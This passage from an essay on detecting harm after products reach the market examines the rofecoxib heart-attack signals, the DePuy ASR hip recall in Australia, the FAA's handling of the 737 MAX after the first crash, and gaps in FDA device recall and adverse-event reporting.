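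An early trial, VIGOR, did give a warning. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen, an older painkiller. Rofecoxib halved serious damage to the stomach and gut, but patients who took it had more heart attacks. The researchers suggested that naproxen might protect the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, they could not tell whether rofecoxib was harming the heart or naproxen was protecting it. Fialuridine's researchers had much the same difficulty interpreting a warning sign without an untreated group.

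Later evidence counted against the harmless explanation. A pooled analysis of the manufacturer's trials found 52 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib and 12 in the control groups, according to a summary by AAFP, an association of American family doctors. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death (2005)* used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health provider. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar drug, and more than three times as high at large doses. Naproxen showed no protective effect. The records ended in December 2001, but the results did not appear until February 2005, after Merck had withdrawn rofecoxib.

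Researchers have since asked how soon *linked health records*, which connect each patient's prescriptions and diagnoses, could have revealed the harm. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) analysed British family doctors' records in two ways. They first compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Over the whole period, current users had an 18% higher risk than past users. The increase became statistically significant three years after the drug's launch.

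In the second analysis, Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared each patient's use of the drug just before a heart attack with the same patient's use several months earlier. If the drug caused heart attacks, patients should have been more likely to be taking it just before the attack. By this method, the harm was detectable after two years, when the estimated risk was 3.9 times as high with the drug as without it. That estimate may be too high, because sales of a new drug are growing, so patients are more likely to be taking it later whether or not it harms them. It is safer to conclude that the harm was detectable after three years, which would still have been more than two years before the drug was withdrawn.

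*Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports an even earlier signal, a risk ratio of 4.5 in European records by the third quarter of 2000. Like the British researchers, this team knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator in 2000 would have had to pick this signal out from many others, including false alarms.

The number of people harmed is uncertain. In the trial that led to the withdrawal, rofecoxib caused 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. Moslemzadeh and colleagues multiply this by 80 million users to get a potential 1.3 million cases. This is probably too high, since many people take painkillers only briefly, and the British data show a clear rise in risk only after three months of continuous use. Even a tenth of that figure would be 130,000 people.

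### Metal-on-metal hips

A *registry* records everyone who receives a particular kind of product and what happens to them, so it provides the total number of users, which voluntary reports lack. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* explains that every Australian hospital that replaces joints sends data to a national registry. The registry's staff check the entries against separate health department data, and almost every hip operation is included.

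The registry was the first to warn about the ASR, a metal-on-metal artificial hip from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson. *What is happening with hip replacement?* (Graves, 2011) gives the history. A version that caps the thigh bone reached Australia in 2003, and one that replaces the whole joint followed in 2004. Australian rules did not require clinical evidence that a new artificial hip was safe or effective. The registry published concerns about the first version in 2006. In 2007 it reported that surgeons had to repeat the operation more than twice as often as with comparable implants. It flagged both versions in 2008 and 2009.

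DePuy withdrew the ASR from Australia in December 2009, after more than 5,500 Australians had received one. It kept selling the implant elsewhere until August 2010. Healio (2010) reported that, by then, British registry data showed that 12% to 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR.

*Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* reports that 10.9% of Australian patients with the first version needed another operation within five years, compared with 4% for other implants of that type. By the formula above, a trial with just 220 patients in each group would have had an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A staged release could have revealed the problem before tens of thousands of operations, but only if DePuy had been willing to wait about five years.

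The registry data revealed the problem even though nobody knew its cause. In 2011, after the recall, Graves wrote that nobody had established why the ASR wore out so quickly. Like test results, registry data are just as valid for a design that nobody understands. Somebody has to record the right outcome, though, which is easy for a repeat operation but not for a family's cough.

How well the Australian system worked is disputed. Graves credits the registry with greatly reducing the implant's use in Australia and making the country the first to recall it. BioSpace's *Australian Regulators Criticized for Waiting Three Years to Recall DePuy* cites a newspaper's estimate that 5,000 Australians received the ASR after the regulator first learned of solid evidence against it. That would be about nine in ten Australian recipients, which seems high given that the implant had been on sale since 2003.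 Even if that estimate is too high, more than three years passed between the first published concern and the withdrawal.

A recall is also much less effective for an implant than for a ventilator. It protects future patients, but removing an implanted hip requires another operation, with its own risks. *Outcomes After Metal-on-metal Hip Revision Surgery Depend on the Reason for Failure* reports that at least 80% of the roughly 1.5 million large metal-on-metal hips of all brands were still in patients.

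### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators may also detect a hazard, estimate its size and still let people use the product. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond, but airlines kept flying the 737 MAX.

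In an analysis completed on 3 December, the FAA forecast more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's 30-year life if nobody fixed the software, according to the final report of the US House Transportation Committee. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019. Between the first crash and March 2019, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft only after the second, FlightGlobal reported.

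The forecast of 15 crashes may have seemed compatible with waiting a few months for a fix. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, so if each flew for 30 years, there would be one crash for every 9,600 years of service. A fleet of 387 aircraft would build up about 226 years of service in seven months, so the chance of a crash before the fix would be roughly 2%.

This depended on the assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If half failed, the same calculation would predict about one crash before July. There was evidence that the assumption was too optimistic. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, while FAA guidance assumed four. The pilot had judged the result catastrophic, and Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The first crash, less than 18 months after the aircraft entered service, was another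 reason to doubt the assumption.

Steve Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the grounding, defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019. Aerospace America reported that the agency had believed its directive was sufficient. Dickson also testified that the FAA had not known the root cause of the first crash. He later wrote to the committee that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role, and had already decided the design needed to change.

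The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the forecast. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, said he was not familiar with its details. A month before the second crash, his agency had told members of Congress that the first was a "one-off". Whoever estimates the ventilator's risk should therefore send the result directly to the person who can stop sales. That person should also see how much the estimate changes if its most doubtful assumption is wrong.

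### How well current systems detect harm

Recent studies of medical devices suggest that many hazards emerge only after approval. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) followed 193 devices that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 35.2% had been through a serious recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, while the main studies before approval had typically followed patients for only six to nine months, according to *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026). Even the two-year stage in the ventilator plan would end before half of such recalls had happened. The true delay may be longer, because devices approved in 2023 had been on the market for only about two years.

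Design or selection problems were the most common cause of recalls, at 37.2%. Life-supporting devices had more recalls than others, but few characteristics of the devices or their pre-approval studies consistently predicted a recall. Reviewers therefore cannot simply reserve surveillance for designs that look risky.

Surveillance also depends on manufacturers reporting problems promptly. American medical device manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a death, injury or malfunction. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a 2025 study of 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 71% arrived on time and 14% were late, including reports of 1,004 deaths. The other 15% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers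 often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) reports that one of them, Becton Dickinson, replied that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records and were not delayed customer complaints.

The incident reports that regulators do receive may contain little information. The FDA said in 2019 that it had ended a programme that let manufacturers summarise many incidents in a spreadsheet. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found the practice had continued under exemptions the FDA never made public. In 57% of these summary reports, the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use. Another 11% were wrongly labelled as covering a single event, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

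*The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. This weakens the case for early approval based on a promise of more evidence later. A staged release avoids the problem if the manufacturer can't expand sales until it provides the evidence.

Regulators could search health records themselves instead of waiting for reports. A 2012 law requires the FDA to set up such a system for devices. In August 2024, MedTech Dive reported that the agency was still planning to start, with two types of device. One obstacle was that health records and insurance claims seldom identify the exact device a patient has. The FDA also leaves most recalls to manufacturers. Companies voluntarily started all 3,934 device recalls between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) by GAO, the US Congress's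 auditing agency.

A household ventilator would probably get less attention than any of these devices. Doctors don't record which ventilator a patient has at home, and few would think to ask. The manufacturer would have to build its own registry of every core's serial number and address, and ask owners for permission to link their entries to their health records. With data from enough homes, researchers could compare lung disease in homes with tangled cores and homes with flat-plate ones, even if no doctor suspected the ventilator.

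Someone outside the company should also receive the complaints. CSPI's *The FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous medical devices* describes how foam in Philips Respironics breathing machines, which blow air into sleeping patients' airways, could break down and release toxic material into the lungs. News organisations found that Philips had received thousands of complaints that it did not pass on to the FDA before it recalled the machines.
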